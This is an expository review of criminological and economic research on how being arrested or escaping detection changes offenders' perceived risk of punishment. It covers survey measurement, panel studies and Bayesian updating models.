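# How being caught or escaping detection changes perceived sanction risk

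## What is perceived sanction risk, and how is it measured?

Perceived sanction risk is a person's own estimate of the probability of being caught and punished for a given violation, such as a car theft, an understated tax return or a missing guard on a factory machine. It is distinct from the catch rate, which is the share of such violations that the authorities detect. Criminologists and economists study the estimate because deterrence, the prevention of offences by the threat of punishment, depends on it. A threat has no deterrent effect if nobody believes it, and people who overestimate the risk may comply even where enforcement is weak.

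*Using Risk of Crime Detection to Study Change in Mechanisms of Decision* (Barnes, Moffitt and colleagues, 2024) divides this process into two links, from actual risk to perception and from perception to choice. It reports good support in earlier research for the second link but only limited support for the first. People's estimates of the risk must therefore come largely from something other than the true catch rate, and experience is an obvious candidate. An arrest or an escape gives people who break rules firsthand evidence that law-abiding people never get.

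The field's vocabulary goes back to the Enlightenment writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. In *Deterrence*, a review of the modern evidence, Nagin defines certainty as the probability of a legal sanction given that someone commits the crime, severity as how onerous the sanction is, and immediacy as the time between the crime and its punishment. Certainty combines several probabilities. Suppose police arrest the offender in one theft out of ten, courts convict half of those arrested, and judges jail a fifth of those convicted. The risk of arrest is then 10 per cent, the risk of conviction 5 per cent and the risk of jail 1 per cent, and any of these could fairly count as "the risk of punishment". Most surveys ask about being caught or arrested, which is defensible because an arrest brings its own harms, such as family censure and the loss of a job or standing, before the case reaches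 court.

Nagin interprets the evidence as showing that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more than the severity of punishment. In Richmond, Virginia, longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect. In California, the threat of a sentence of 25 years or more for a third serious offence lowered arrests by about 20 per cent among people with two such convictions, but the cost probably far exceeded the benefit.

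Researchers also distinguish general deterrence, the effect of a threat on people at large, from specific deterrence, the effect of a punishment on the person who receives it. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, link general deterrence to learning from the experience of others and specific deterrence to learning from one's own. The term "specific deterrence" is a little unfortunate because it assumes that punishment reduces offending. Nagin warns that punishment may make a person more inclined to offend, and he and his co-authors concluded that prison, compared with sanctions outside prison, either has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it.

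### The decision rule

The economics of crime starts from an essay of 1968 by Gary Becker, reprinted as Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*. He treated offending as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if the utility he expects from it exceeds the utility he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. Lochner (2003), in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, a working paper that appeared in the American Economic Review in 2007, reduces this to a rule that fits on one line:

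$$\text{offend if } B > \hat{p} \times J$$

Here $B$ is the benefit of the crime, $J$ is the harm the punishment would do to the person punished, and $\hat{p}$ is his perceived probability of arrest. Dividing both sides by $J$ gives the threshold $B/J$, and he offends whenever $\hat{p}$ is below it.

Suppose three young men are each considering a theft worth 400 dollars, and each would pay 2,000 dollars to avoid the punishment. Each will steal if he thinks the chance of being caught is below 20 per cent. The first thinks it is 5 per cent, which gives an expected cost of 100 dollars, so he steals. The second thinks it is 15 per cent, which gives 300 dollars, so he also steals. The third thinks it is 40 per cent, which gives 800 dollars, so he doesn't. The true chance is 10 per cent for all three, which gives an expected cost of 200 dollars, so on average the theft would have been worthwhile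 for each of them. They decide differently because they act on the risk they perceive rather than the true risk.

Now let the police triple the catch rate to 30 per cent. The theft has become a losing bet, at a true expected cost of 600 dollars, and yet both thieves carry on until something changes their minds. If an arrest adds ten points to a man's estimate, it takes the one who believed 15 per cent over the threshold, and he stops. The one who believed 5 per cent now believes 15 and goes on stealing. The same lesson, fully learned by both, changes the conduct of only one, so a study that looks only at behaviour can miss real learning. (The converse also holds: a change in behaviour after an arrest need not come from a change in belief, because an arrest can cost a man his job or his friends too.)

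For this rule, Lochner assumes that people know the benefit and the punishment beforehand, and that nobody commits a crime just to find out how risky it is. The rule also ignores attitudes to risk, which Becker's fuller version includes. A 10 per cent chance of losing 2,000 dollars and a 20 per cent chance of losing 1,000 have the same expected cost, but people who dislike risk find the first worse and people who enjoy risk find the second worse. Becker concluded that if certainty deters offenders more than severity, offenders must on balance like risk. Nagin's point about the harm that comes with arrest itself suggests a more ordinary explanation. If much of the harm to offenders comes from the arrest, a longer sentence increases only part of the expected harm, while a higher chance of arrest increases all of it.

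According to Lochner, much of the economic literature on crime after Becker implicitly assumed that people know the arrest rate and respond immediately when it changes. Becker himself did not claim that offenders have perfect knowledge. If beliefs about the arrest rate can be wrong, it matters how people form and revise those beliefs.

In probability theory, a person's estimate before new evidence is called the prior, and the estimate afterwards is the posterior. A boy who has never stolen a car still has a prior for the risk of arrest, formed from films, the talk of friends and the number of patrol cars on his street. If he steals one and isn't caught, his revised estimate is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next theft. Bayesian updating means revising by the rule of probability that weighs the new evidence against the prior, so a loosely held belief changes a lot and a firmly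 held one hardly changes. Evidence also changes a belief more when it is surprising, so someone who already thought arrest unlikely learns little from an escape but a good deal from an arrest.

### Asking people for a number

Researchers cannot observe beliefs directly, so they ask people how likely they think punishment is. Lochner's main source is the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, a United States panel of about 9,000 people who were aged 12 to 16 in that year. Interviewers asked them, "What is the percent chance you would be arrested if you stole a car?" They also asked for the percent chance that, after such an arrest, the police or a court would let them go, or that they would pay a fine or serve time in jail. In his other source, the older National Youth Survey, respondents gave their chance of being "ticketed/arrested" in steps of a tenth, separately for petty theft, larger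 theft, break-ins and assault.

Many studies have respondents answer in words instead. Roche, Pickett and colleagues (2022), in *On the Measurement of Subjective Apprehension Risk*, found little agreement on method in the recent literature. Some researchers ask respondents how likely they are to be caught, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Others ask for a percentage, and still others use an eleven-point scale with verbal labels and treat each step as ten percentage points. Almost a third of the recent studies they tabulated use one data set, Pathways to Desistance, which followed 1,354 serious young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years.

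Answers are imprecise even in the percentage format, which looks the most exact. In the 1997 youth survey they bunch at 0, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent, and so many teenagers probably did not each estimate the risk at exactly 75. Someone who says 50 may mean an even chance or may have no idea, and researchers cannot tell which from the answer. Bunching makes learning especially hard to study, because a boy whose belief moves from 50 to 57 will probably say 50 again, and one whose belief moves a little further may jump to 75. More than a quarter of the respondents gave the same answer from one year to the next. Across the whole sample, the correlation between one year's answer and the next was only about 0.32, which is low for a measure of belief.

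Randomised experiments confirm that people's numerical estimates of arrest risk are easily swayed. In *Testing the Transitivity of Reported Risk Perceptions*, Thomas, Hamilton and Loughran (2018) ran three experiments with college students, varying the order of the questions and the anchors, which are numbers respondents see before giving their own. In a plan for the study, Hamilton and colleagues proposed using made-up probabilities that some risky behaviour would end badly. Both the anchors and the question order shifted the arrest risks that students reported, though neither has any bearing on the actual risk of arrest. However, the students' ranking of crimes by risk held up under the anchors. In experiments with national samples of American adults, Roche and colleagues likewise judged numerical estimates unlikely to be precise or durable, and many of their respondents seemed to prefer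 thinking about risk in words.

These faults matter much more for some purposes than for others. A single answer of 60 per cent carries almost no information as a probability. Comparisons between crimes are more reliable. Average changes over time are probably more reliable too when the same people are asked the same question in the same way each time, since any distortion from the questionnaire should stay roughly constant. The averages also seem to respond to real changes in legal treatment. Nagin reports an analysis by Randi Hjalmarsson of the 1997 youth survey, in which young American men's estimates of their chance of jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age at which they pass from juvenile to adult courts. She found no convincing evidence that their offending changed. The answers also have some predictive value. Barnes and colleagues cite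 earlier work on a cohort born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in which people who perceived a higher risk at 18 reported less crime at 26, even after adjustment for social class and self-control.

From interviews with 985 members of the same cohort between the ages of 18 and 38, Barnes and colleagues concluded that people may have a general sense of detection risk that affects their answers about particular offences. Lochner similarly found correlations of 0.33 to 0.69 between men's estimates for different crimes in the National Youth Survey. Researchers therefore have some reason to look for the effect of, say, a shoplifting arrest in answers about crimes involving cars, though the answers are only loosely related.

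### How far belief is from fact

In Lochner's data on young men from the 1997 survey, there was about one arrest for every ten thefts they reported of something worth more than 50 dollars. Official arrest rates are similar after he adjusts them for thefts that victims don't report to the police: 5.4 per cent for larceny, 7.6 per cent for burglary and 10.0 per cent for car theft. The young men's beliefs about their chance of arrest differed greatly from these rates.

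| Young men in the 1997 survey | Average perceived chance of arrest for stealing a car |
|---|---|
| All | 60.5% |
| Those who stole something worth over 50 dollars in the past year | 50.5% |
| Those who stole a car in the past year | 44.8% |
| Average weighted by each person's number of thefts over 50 dollars | 39.3% |

The last row, which weights each youth's answer by his number of thefts, is the fairest comparison with an arrest rate, because arrest rates count thefts and a few prolific thieves commit many of them. If each youth had judged his own risk correctly, the weighted average would match the sample's arrest rate of about 9 per cent, but it is more than four times as high. Even the young men who had stolen cars put their risk at 40 to 50 per cent. Lochner finds this surprising, since one would expect people who think arrest is unlikely to be the ones who steal.

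People who would be easily caught stealing may know this and not steal. Their high estimates would then be correct but would not show up in arrest statistics, which could explain the high estimates in the sample as a whole. It cannot explain why people who do steal also give high estimates. Lochner suggests that they may have misread the question and given the chance that someone who steals cars, perhaps repeatedly, is ever arrested for it. This is plausible because young men who stole at all reported nearly seven thefts a year on average, and seven thefts at a 10 per cent risk each give a 52 per cent chance of at least one arrest, if the risks are independent. The survey's own ratio of people arrested for theft to people who reported a theft is lower, about 0.3, so misreading would explain much of the gap but not all of it. Lochner also notes that other work on the same survey found little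 evidence that its respondents fail to grasp probability, although people who understand probability can still misread a question.

He also suggests that respondents may have had a random car in mind, whereas a thief picks one he can get away with stealing. If so, the thieves are well informed and the question measures the wrong risk. People also tend to overestimate the risk of rare events. The anchoring experiments raise another possibility, that the answers were too unstable to compare with an arrest rate. Lochner concedes that nobody can know for sure how people interpret the question. He thinks the useful test is whether the answers change with new information and predict behaviour.

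The National Youth Survey shows a similar mismatch. Men put their chance of arrest at 34 per cent for stealing something worth 5 dollars or less, 58 per cent for a theft of more than 50 dollars, 62 per cent for a break-in and 72 per cent for an assault. The official rates for 1986, again adjusted for unreported crime, were 5.5 per cent for larceny, 7.4 per cent for burglary and 20.4 per cent for assault. The men ranked the crimes correctly but greatly overestimated the chance of arrest for each, much as the student experiments would suggest. Beliefs also follow local enforcement only loosely. In the 1997 survey, Lochner found a weak positive correlation between beliefs and county arrest rates for car theft, which faded once he accounted for age, race and residence in a metropolitan area. All his background variables together, including local arrest rates, explained no more than 3 per cent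 of the variation in beliefs. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) reported that perceptions of punishment were still poorly calibrated to actual punishment. People can, however, notice enforcement they encounter directly. Barnes and colleagues describe an experiment in the Netherlands in which police stopped moped riders more often, and the riders' perceived risk changed in response.

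Despite these measurement problems, in both of Lochner's surveys people who commit a crime report a lower risk of arrest for it than people who do not. Among men in the National Youth Survey, those who had attacked someone put the risk at 55 per cent, while the rest put it at 73 per cent. People who think arrest is unlikely may be more willing to offend, or offenders may really be harder to catch. Offenders may also have started with the same beliefs as everyone else and lowered their estimates after getting away with a crime.

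## Does getting away with an offence lower perceived risk?

Criminologists call the fall in perceived sanction risk after offending the "experiential effect". The usual explanation is that most offences go undetected, so people who commit them learn that the risk is lower than they had feared. The evidence mostly supports this, although the effect is modest and may not last. For about ten years, researchers who measured the effect mistook it for deterrence.

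Surveys in the 1970s typically asked people, in a single sitting, how likely they thought arrest was and which offences they had committed. Those who had offended tended to give lower estimates, and researchers concluded that fear of arrest had kept the others from offending. By 1978, Gary Jensen and two co-authors thought this relation was dependable enough for beliefs about punishment to be included in theories of delinquency alongside class, age and gender. Saltzman, Paternoster and colleagues quote this claim and dispute it in *Deterrent and Experiential Effects* (1982).

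### Cause and effect in the wrong order

A survey that asks about today's beliefs and last year's offences measures the supposed cause after the supposed effect. Suppose a hundred students all put the risk of arrest for smoking marijuana at 40 per cent. Over the next year half of them smoke it, the police catch nobody, and the smokers' estimate drops to 20 per cent. A researcher who surveys them at the end of the year finds the smokers at 20 and the abstainers at 40, and wrongly concludes that fear of arrest stopped the abstainers from smoking. All the students had the same belief at the start of the year, so fear cannot explain who smoked.

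The deterrence interpretation holds only if beliefs about risk are stable, so that a person's answer now matches the one they would have given before the offence. Matthew Silberman questioned this assumption in 1976, and in 1981 David Greenberg raised the same objection to a survey of adults by Grasmick and Green, who had found a correlation of −0.40 between perceived punishment and past offending. (Correlations range from −1 to 1, and the negative value here means that people who had offended more tended to perceive less risk.) Grasmick and Green had interviewed each person only once, so nobody could tell whether Greenberg was right.

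### The two-wave panels

A panel study interviews the same people more than once, so it can relate their beliefs to their later behaviour. Saltzman and her colleagues published the first one on this question. They interviewed 300 students at a large American state university twice, a year apart, about petty theft, marijuana use and writing cheques they couldn't cover. They measured the deterrent effect by correlating the risk students perceived at the first interview with their offending over the following year. They measured the experiential effect by correlating that year's offending with the risk students perceived at the end of it. When students judged other people's chances of arrest, the deterrent correlation was weaker than the experiential one for every offence. When students judged their own chances, the study found modest correlations for both effects.

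*Estimating Perceptual Stability and Deterrent Effects* (Paternoster, Saltzman and colleagues, 1983) extended the analysis to five offences and added 262 high-school students, who filled in questionnaires six months apart. Perceived risk was not stable, even over six months. The college students rated their own chance of arrest on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and their average rating fell over the year for every offence except vandalism. The high-school students estimated how many of the next 100 offenders in their town would be caught, and these estimates fell for every offence except under-age drinking.

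The correlations for the college students' own risk of arrest were as follows.

| Offence | Offending in the year before interview 1, and risk perceived at interview 1 | Offending between interviews, and risk perceived at interview 2 | Risk perceived at interview 1, and offending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty theft | −0.16 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Theft of 10 to 100 dollars | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
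| Marijuana use | −0.16 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Bad cheques | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Vandalism | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.11 |

The first two columns of figures show correlations between past behaviour and present belief, as the old surveys did. Calling these correlations an effect of experience doesn't prove that experience changed belief. The panel adds the last column, the only one in which belief comes before behaviour, and its figures are small.

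The comparison between the last two columns does allow a test. Suppose that low estimates simply made some students more willing to offend, and that those students repeated their low estimates a year later. The later answer would then be related to the offending only through the earlier one, so the middle figure could not be larger than the figure on the right. For bad cheques it is nearly three times as large. The ratio is about the same for thefts of 10 to 100 dollars, but only 3 per cent of the students committed one, which is about nine people. Almost a third wrote a bad cheque, and so the case for learning rests mainly on them. (A bad cheque usually carries its writer's name, so presumably the students learned that banks seldom call the police, rather than that they had escaped notice.)

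Marijuana doesn't fit the pattern, because its two figures are practically equal and the gap between users and abstainers didn't widen over the year. Perceived risk for marijuana still fell more than for most other offences, but abstainers' estimates probably fell too, which their own experience cannot explain. Later work by both early research teams also found no reliable experiential effect for marijuana, though it did find one for petty theft, bad cheques, shoplifting and cheating in exams. Saltzman and her colleagues suspected that the users had already learned what they could about the risk when they first tried the drug, probably at high school.

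The students may simply have guessed too high the first time and corrected themselves the second. This would be an example of regression to the mean, in which extreme first answers tend to move towards the average when people answer the same question again. Paternoster and colleagues reply that the offence with the highest estimates should then have shown the largest fall, whereas the estimates for marijuana were the lowest and fell the most. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't rule out a general change in how students saw enforcement.

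Minor and Harry (1982), in *Deterrent and Experiential Effects in Perceptual Deterrence Research*, repeated the exercise with only three months between interviews. A longer gap can make a cause of offending look like its result. A student might hear in October that nobody gets arrested, lower his estimate of the risk, start writing bad cheques in November and report the low estimate in January. His belief would have changed before the offence, but a yearly survey would make it look as if the offence had changed his belief. If this happened often, a shorter gap should strengthen the deterrent correlation, because the earlier answer would reflect beliefs held closer to the time of the offence. Minor and Harry still found experiential effects consistently larger than deterrent ones. Some such cases could still occur within three months, but fewer than within a year.

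The two teams disagreed about who lowers their estimate of the risk after getting away with an offence. Saltzman and her colleagues thought it was people new to the offence. In the college sample, 61 per cent of those who wrote a bad cheque between interviews had never done so before, compared with 5 per cent of the petty thieves. Minor and Harry reanalysed the same data alongside their own and found the effect mostly among people who had started with high estimates, whether or not the offence was new to them. Their explanation, naivety, makes more sense as an account of learning, since only someone who overestimates a risk has reason to lower their estimate. The pattern could also come from the scale, because a student who has already answered "very unlikely" cannot give a lower answer. In *Perceptual Change in the National Youth Survey*, Pogarsky, Kim and Paternoster (2005) found that previous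 offending did not reduce the influence of more recent offending on perceived risk, which also counts against novelty as the whole explanation.

### What remains after adjustment

People who strongly disapprove of theft may both avoid stealing and believe that thieves get caught, without either the belief or the behaviour causing the other. In *Perceived Risk and Social Control*, Paternoster, Saltzman and colleagues (1983) tried to account for this with the same 300 college students. They counted how many of the five offences each student had committed and adjusted for moral beliefs, the expected disapproval of family and friends, grades, attachments and what students felt they had to lose.

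Before adjustment, the experiential correlation was −0.33 and the deterrent correlation was −0.18. After adjustment, the deterrent effect disappeared, with a slightly positive coefficient of 0.058, and the experiential coefficient shrank to −0.138. This means that a student who had committed two more of the five kinds of offence rated his risk about a fifth of a point lower on the five-point scale. The difference is small, and the direction of causation is still partly an assumption, because the data on offending and perceived risk both come from the first interview. According to a footnote in the paper, theory rather than the data justifies reading the association as an effect of experience.

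Another footnote reports that, of the 169 students who had offended in the year before the first interview, the police had arrested only eight and had stopped or questioned another 40 without arresting them. Among the 121 whom nobody had discovered, the correlation between offending and perceived risk was −0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. It was −0.24 among those stopped or questioned and −0.35 among those arrested. If escaping detection lowers perceived risk, the negative correlation should be strongest among the undiscovered students. Eight arrests are far too few to support a conclusion, and the figures compare offenders only with each other, so they miss any effect of a first offence. Still, they show that these student samples were of little use for comparing the effects of escaping detection with those of being caught.

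Paternoster's (1987) review of work from 1972 to 1986, *Deterrent Effect of the Perceived Certainty and Severity of Punishment*, concluded that correlations between offending and perceived risk in single surveys probably reflected experience. All the longitudinal evidence came from North America until Hirtenlehner and Wikström (2017) used a British panel in *Experience or deterrence?*. They also found that the association between past offending and current estimates of risk mostly reflected experience, and they found very little support for deterrence. The risk of arrest may still deter some people, since survey answers are noisy and noise weakens any correlation between estimated risk and later conduct.

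### Counting arrests against offences

A better test of learning requires people who have been caught reasonably often, and a record of how often they were not caught. A man who has written hundreds of bad cheques and been arrested twice has more arrests than a man who wrote one and was arrested for it, but he has much better reason to feel safe. Horney and Marshall, in *Perceived Risk of Arrest and Behavioral Experience*, argue that earlier studies found little effect of arrest because they counted arrests without considering how many offences people had committed.

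Horney and Marshall analysed interviews with 1,061 men entering prison in Nebraska. Each man went month by month through a calendar covering up to 36 months before the arrest that had led to his sentence. He reported how often he had committed each of nine crimes and how many of those offences had ended in arrest. Dividing arrests by offences gave his arrest ratio. He also rated his chance of arrest for each crime from 0 to 100 per cent.

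Among men active in a crime, those with a higher ratio tended to perceive a higher risk. This was true for all nine crimes, and the correlation was statistically significant for seven, ranging from 0.11 for drug dealing to 0.44 for robbing businesses. But a man's total number of arrests was negatively related to perceived risk for every crime, probably because it mostly measures how much crime he has committed.

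| Crime | Active, never arrested for it | Arrested for under half of offences | Arrested for over half | Not active in this crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 34.9% | 33.6% | 51.1% | 55.4% |
| Robbing businesses | 26.2% | 51.3% | 63.8% | 69.9% |
| Car theft | 29.5% | 40.0% | 49.3% | 58.6% |
| Drug dealing | 41.1% | 53.7% | 77.5% | 61.8% |
| Simple average of all nine crimes | 41% | 50% | 62% | 62% |

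The averages in the bottom row suggest that the police had to catch a man for more than half of his offences before he judged the risk as high as men who didn't commit that crime (the inactive men) did. Horney and Marshall say the inactive men gave the highest estimates, but that is true for only four of the nine crimes. The inactive men had all committed other felonies, so the comparison is between groups of offenders. A man's beliefs about the risk seem to depend partly on his record in the particular crime.

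In the table, men's estimates of their risk rise with their own arrest ratios, which looks like ordinary inference. This is also evidence against the old psychoanalytic idea, used by Donald Claster in 1967, that delinquents give low estimates because of a delusion of "magical immunity" from arrest. But Horney and Marshall interviewed each man only once, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate deterrence from experience. A man with a low arrest ratio for burglary may have chosen it because he always thought, correctly, that it was safe.

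### The same adolescents in different years

To avoid this problem, Kaiser, Huss and Reinecke (2022), in *Revisiting the Experiential Effect*, compared the same people over time, using a panel of 3,259 adolescents in Duisburg, western Germany. They used the adolescents' own reports to calculate detection rates, the share of offences that the police detected. If a girl shoplifts ten times and the police find out about one of the thefts, her detection rate is 10 per cent. Comparing these rates with perceived risk shows which adolescents misjudge their chances of being caught.

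The comparison itself uses a fixed-effects model. In its simplest form this is

$$\hat{p}_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta \, O_{it} + e_{it}$$

Here $\hat{p}_{it}$ is the risk that person $i$ perceives in period $t$, and $O_{it}$ is 1 if he offended in that period and 0 if he didn't. The term $\alpha_i$ captures his stable traits, such as a lasting habit of giving low answers, and $e_{it}$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The coefficient $\beta$ is the average difference in perceived risk between a person's periods with and without offending. A boy who answers 60 per cent in two years without offending and 40 in the year he shoplifts contributes a fall of 20 points. A boy who answers 20 and shoplifts every year contributes nothing, although in a single survey he would have seemed to be strong evidence that offending lowers perceived risk.

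The results mostly fit the learning account. Police rarely detected the offences, and adolescents, especially those with no experience of crime, tended to overestimate the risk. Their estimates fell when they offended, mainly among those who overestimated the risk during periods when they were not offending, much as Minor and Harry's naivety explanation predicts. Undetected offending is therefore a good explanation of the fall, but the evidence is indirect because adolescents were not randomly assigned to offend and escape detection.

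In a companion study, *Differential updating and morality*, Kaiser, Huss and Schaerff (2022) found that when adolescents' detection rate rose, perceived risk increased more among those with weak morals than among those with strong morals. This within-person comparison supports Horney and Marshall's emphasis on the ratio, at least for young people who don't already rule out crime on principle.

In the main Duisburg study, adolescents' estimates of the risk of being caught appeared to return to their starting level when they stopped offending. This surprised Kaiser and colleagues. If people learn from evidence, an escape should keep their estimates lower until something contradicts it, and a year without offending provides no new information about the catch rate. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that the learning argument may need revising to allow for a short-lived effect, which they call good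 news for policy because the lowered estimate would encourage further offending only for a while.

Deterrence could produce the same rise and fall in perceived risk. Suppose a boy's estimate dips for some unrelated reason, such as a new group of friends, and he offends while it is low and stops when it recovers. A fixed-effects model removes lasting differences between people, but it cannot by itself show which of two things that change together came first. Age can also distort the comparison. Decrop, McManamon and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive loopholes of crime*, followed 1,170 young men from the Pathways study for seven years and found that perceived punishment rose across adolescence. If offending declines over the same years, the two will move in opposite directions even if nobody learns from an escape, so researchers have to remove the common age trend before they attribute the change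 to experience. These explanations have more trouble accounting for why the fall is concentrated among overestimators, which is the best reason to think that at least part of the effect is learning.

### Are offenders just getting better at it?

Offenders may lower their estimates because practice makes them harder to catch, in which case their own risk has fallen too. *Proactive Criminal Thinking and Restrictive Deterrence*, a study of drug dealers, presumes that experienced offenders are more alert to subtle clues in their surroundings. An individual's risk can also differ greatly from the average. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, a systematic review, gives the example of an office worker who belongs to no gang and sells small amounts of cannabis in a city that punishes 5 per cent of its drug offenders each year. He has reason to think that this figure overstates his risk.

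Skill could account for part of the Nebraska results, since a skilled burglar would have both a low arrest ratio and a low estimate of the risk. It explains the other results less well. In the college panel, the effect was clearest for bad cheques, and most people who committed that offence between interviews were beginners with little time to improve. The Duisburg adolescents' estimates went back up when they stopped offending, and a skill shouldn't disappear that quickly. They had also overestimated the risk at first, so their estimates could fall a long way without any improvement in skill.

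## How much should one arrest or one escape change the estimate?

An offender who gets away with a theft has reason to lower his estimate of the risk, but how far he should lower it depends on what he believed before and how sure he was. The exact change can be calculated using probability theory. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Study of Individual Perceptions*, an early version of his work on young men's beliefs about arrest, Lochner (2001) derived this change for crime and then simulated a population that learns this way. Learning this way has some odd consequences, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

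### The updating rule

A young man who doesn't know his risk of arrest may think many values are possible. The mean of those values, $E$, is the number he would give in a survey, and their variance, $V$, measures how widely they spread around it. $V$ is zero if he is certain that the risk is 30 per cent, and larger if he says 30 but wouldn't be surprised by 10 or 50.

Suppose he steals something and the police arrest him. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each possible risk $\pi$ by the probability of an arrest if that were the true risk, which is just $\pi$. It then divides by $E$ so that the weights still add up to one. High values gain weight and low values lose it. Since the variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, his new estimate is

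$$E_{\text{arrest}} = \frac{\text{mean of } \pi^2}{E} = \frac{V + E^2}{E} = E + \frac{V}{E}$$

After an escape the multiplier is $1-\pi$ and the divisor is $1-E$, which gives

$$E_{\text{escape}} = \frac{E - (V + E^2)}{1 - E} = E - \frac{V}{1 - E}$$

Both changes are proportional to $V$, and the less expected event has the larger effect. At an estimate of 10 per cent, an arrest raises the estimate nine times as much as an escape lowers it. The two changes balance exactly once they are weighted by how likely he thinks each event is, so he cannot expect his next theft to lower his estimate on average. (If he did expect that, he should have lowered it already.)

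Lochner illustrates the rule with beta distributions, which reduce it to counting arrests and escapes. A man whose belief is Beta(3,7) estimates his chance of arrest at 3 in 10, as if he had seen three arrests and seven escapes, even if his belief comes from films and gossip. Each arrest adds one to the first number, and each escape adds one to the second.

| Belief | Estimate before | After one arrest | After one escape |
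|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, Beta(3,7) | 30% | 36.4% | 27.3% |
| Veteran, Beta(30,70) | 30% | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| No idea, Beta(1,1) | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The novice and the veteran would give an interviewer the same estimate, but an arrest changes the novice's estimate about nine times as much. Surveys that ask only for that estimate therefore collect just one of the two things a researcher needs to predict the change.

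The same counting works for a longer record. Suppose the initial belief is worth $s$ imagined offences, and the man then commits $t$ real ones and suffers $n$ arrests. His estimate changes by

$$\frac{n - tE}{s + t}$$

The numerator is the number of arrests he had minus the number he expected. If the novice expects three arrests from ten thefts and has only one, his estimate falls from 30 to 20 per cent. An arrest makes his estimate higher than it would otherwise have been, but he may still end the year feeling safer than he began it. This is why Horney and Marshall had to compare their Nebraska prisoners by arrests per offence rather than by arrests alone.

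### What follows if people learn this way

An arrest or escape early in a criminal career should change a person's estimate of the risk more than a later one, because each new event is a smaller part of an experienced offender's evidence. Lochner also expects smaller changes for crimes that people commit often, since they learn the risk of those crimes quickly.

Active offenders should also become too optimistic as a group, even if each one updates his estimate correctly, because those who escape arrest are more likely to continue. Suppose a hundred men start with the novice's Beta(3,7) belief, which puts the risk at 30 per cent, and that this is the true risk. Each will steal as long as his estimate stays below 35 per cent. After one theft each, the police have arrested thirty of them, who raise their estimates to 36 per cent and stop. The other seventy lower theirs to 27 per cent and carry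 on. A researcher who interviews the men at this point finds that the active thieves underestimate the risk and the former thieves overestimate it, although the whole group's average is still 30 per cent.

Lochner simulated 200,000 histories for each of three groups whose beliefs were correct on average at the start. From the second period on, active offenders in every group underestimated their risk and the others overestimated it. This selection could produce the gap between offenders and non-offenders in real surveys, but it can't explain why real car thieves overestimate the risk. High starting beliefs would help explain that. A boy who starts with a Beta(6,4) belief, which has a mean of 60 per cent, and steals seven times without an arrest still puts the risk at 35 per cent.

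The men who stop receive no more evidence. Suppose the true risk is only 10 per cent, and a novice who starts with an estimate of 30 per cent is caught on his first theft. His estimate rises to 36 per cent and stays there because he gives up stealing. If he had continued through fifty thefts, with five arrests, it would have fallen to about 13 per cent. Researchers on learning call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Lochner describes the mechanism without using the name.

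People who underestimate the risk of being caught keep offending and eventually see evidence that they are wrong, but people who overestimate it stop or never start, so they don't get the experience that would correct them. In Lochner's model, nobody who abstains ever returns to crime, so offending declines with age even if the rewards and punishments stay the same. He notes that some people might return if they could learn about the risk without offending. The Duisburg adolescents do not fit this model, because their estimates rose again after they stopped offending.

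Changes in policing should take effect slowly. If people learn only from their own record, a higher catch rate does nothing until the police have made some of the extra arrests. The reduction in crime in the next period then depends on how many people are close to their threshold, how unsure they are, and how low their estimates were. In Lochner's simulations, a permanent 5 per cent rise in the chance of arrest reduced the share of people offending by nearly 1 per cent after ten years in the groups with low and medium risks, and by about half as much in the group with the highest risk. A single period of tougher policing produced much of the early effect, because people who had quit offending did not start again when enforcement relaxed.

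In Lochner's later, fuller model of the 1997 youth survey, raising the true chance of arrest by about a third had very little effect on average beliefs or on theft, because few thefts end in arrest and each arrest changes beliefs only modestly. Raising everyone's perceived risk by five percentage points each year cut thefts of more than 50 dollars by about half. This second result is very uncertain. At the lower end of Lochner's range of uncertainty, the effect of perceived risk on crime is nearly 70 per cent smaller. The difference between the two results still matters for policy, because beliefs can have a large effect on crime even when arrests do little to change them.

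### What happened to people's estimates

Lochner tested for learning among the young men in the 1997 survey with yearly interviews from 1997 to 2000. He estimated how their perceived risk of arrest for car theft changed if they had stolen something worth more than $50 since the last interview, and how much an arrest for theft added to that change. The results below are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

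| Method | Effect of stealing | Additional effect of an arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief since last year | −4.1 (2.4) | +8.7 (4.1) |
| Present belief, adjusted for last year's | −8.7 (2.3) | +9.3 (3.9) |
| The same, also removing stable differences between people | −9.3 (3.6) | +10.0 (6.3) |

When a thief is arrested, the effects of the theft and the arrest together raise his estimate by 4.6 points on the first method and by less than one point on the other two, where the arrest roughly cancels the effect of the theft. Arrested thieves therefore end the year with higher estimates than thieves who escaped, but not much higher than their own estimates at the start. Lochner's summary, that people who are arrested raise their estimates, is easy to misread as describing a large rise over the year.

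The Bayesian rule gives a way to judge whether an arrest effect of about 9 percentage points is large. If someone commits one offence, his estimate after an arrest is $1/(s+1)$ higher than it would have been after an escape, where $s$ is the number of imagined offences his prior belief is worth. A difference of 9 points implies that $s$ is about ten, as for the novice in the example, which seems plausible for teenagers.

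The effect of escaping arrest is harder to explain with this kind of updating. Suppose a boy puts the risk at 60 per cent and holds that estimate as firmly as if it rested on ten offences. If he then steals seven times without an arrest, roughly the yearly average number of thefts among those who stole, his estimate should drop 25 points, but Lochner estimates a fall of between 4 and 9 points. A few prolific thieves probably pull up the average, so the typical thief had fewer escapes to learn from. The survey also asked only about the risk for car theft, while most of the thefts were of other things. But the evidence doesn't suggest that people overreact to their escapes.

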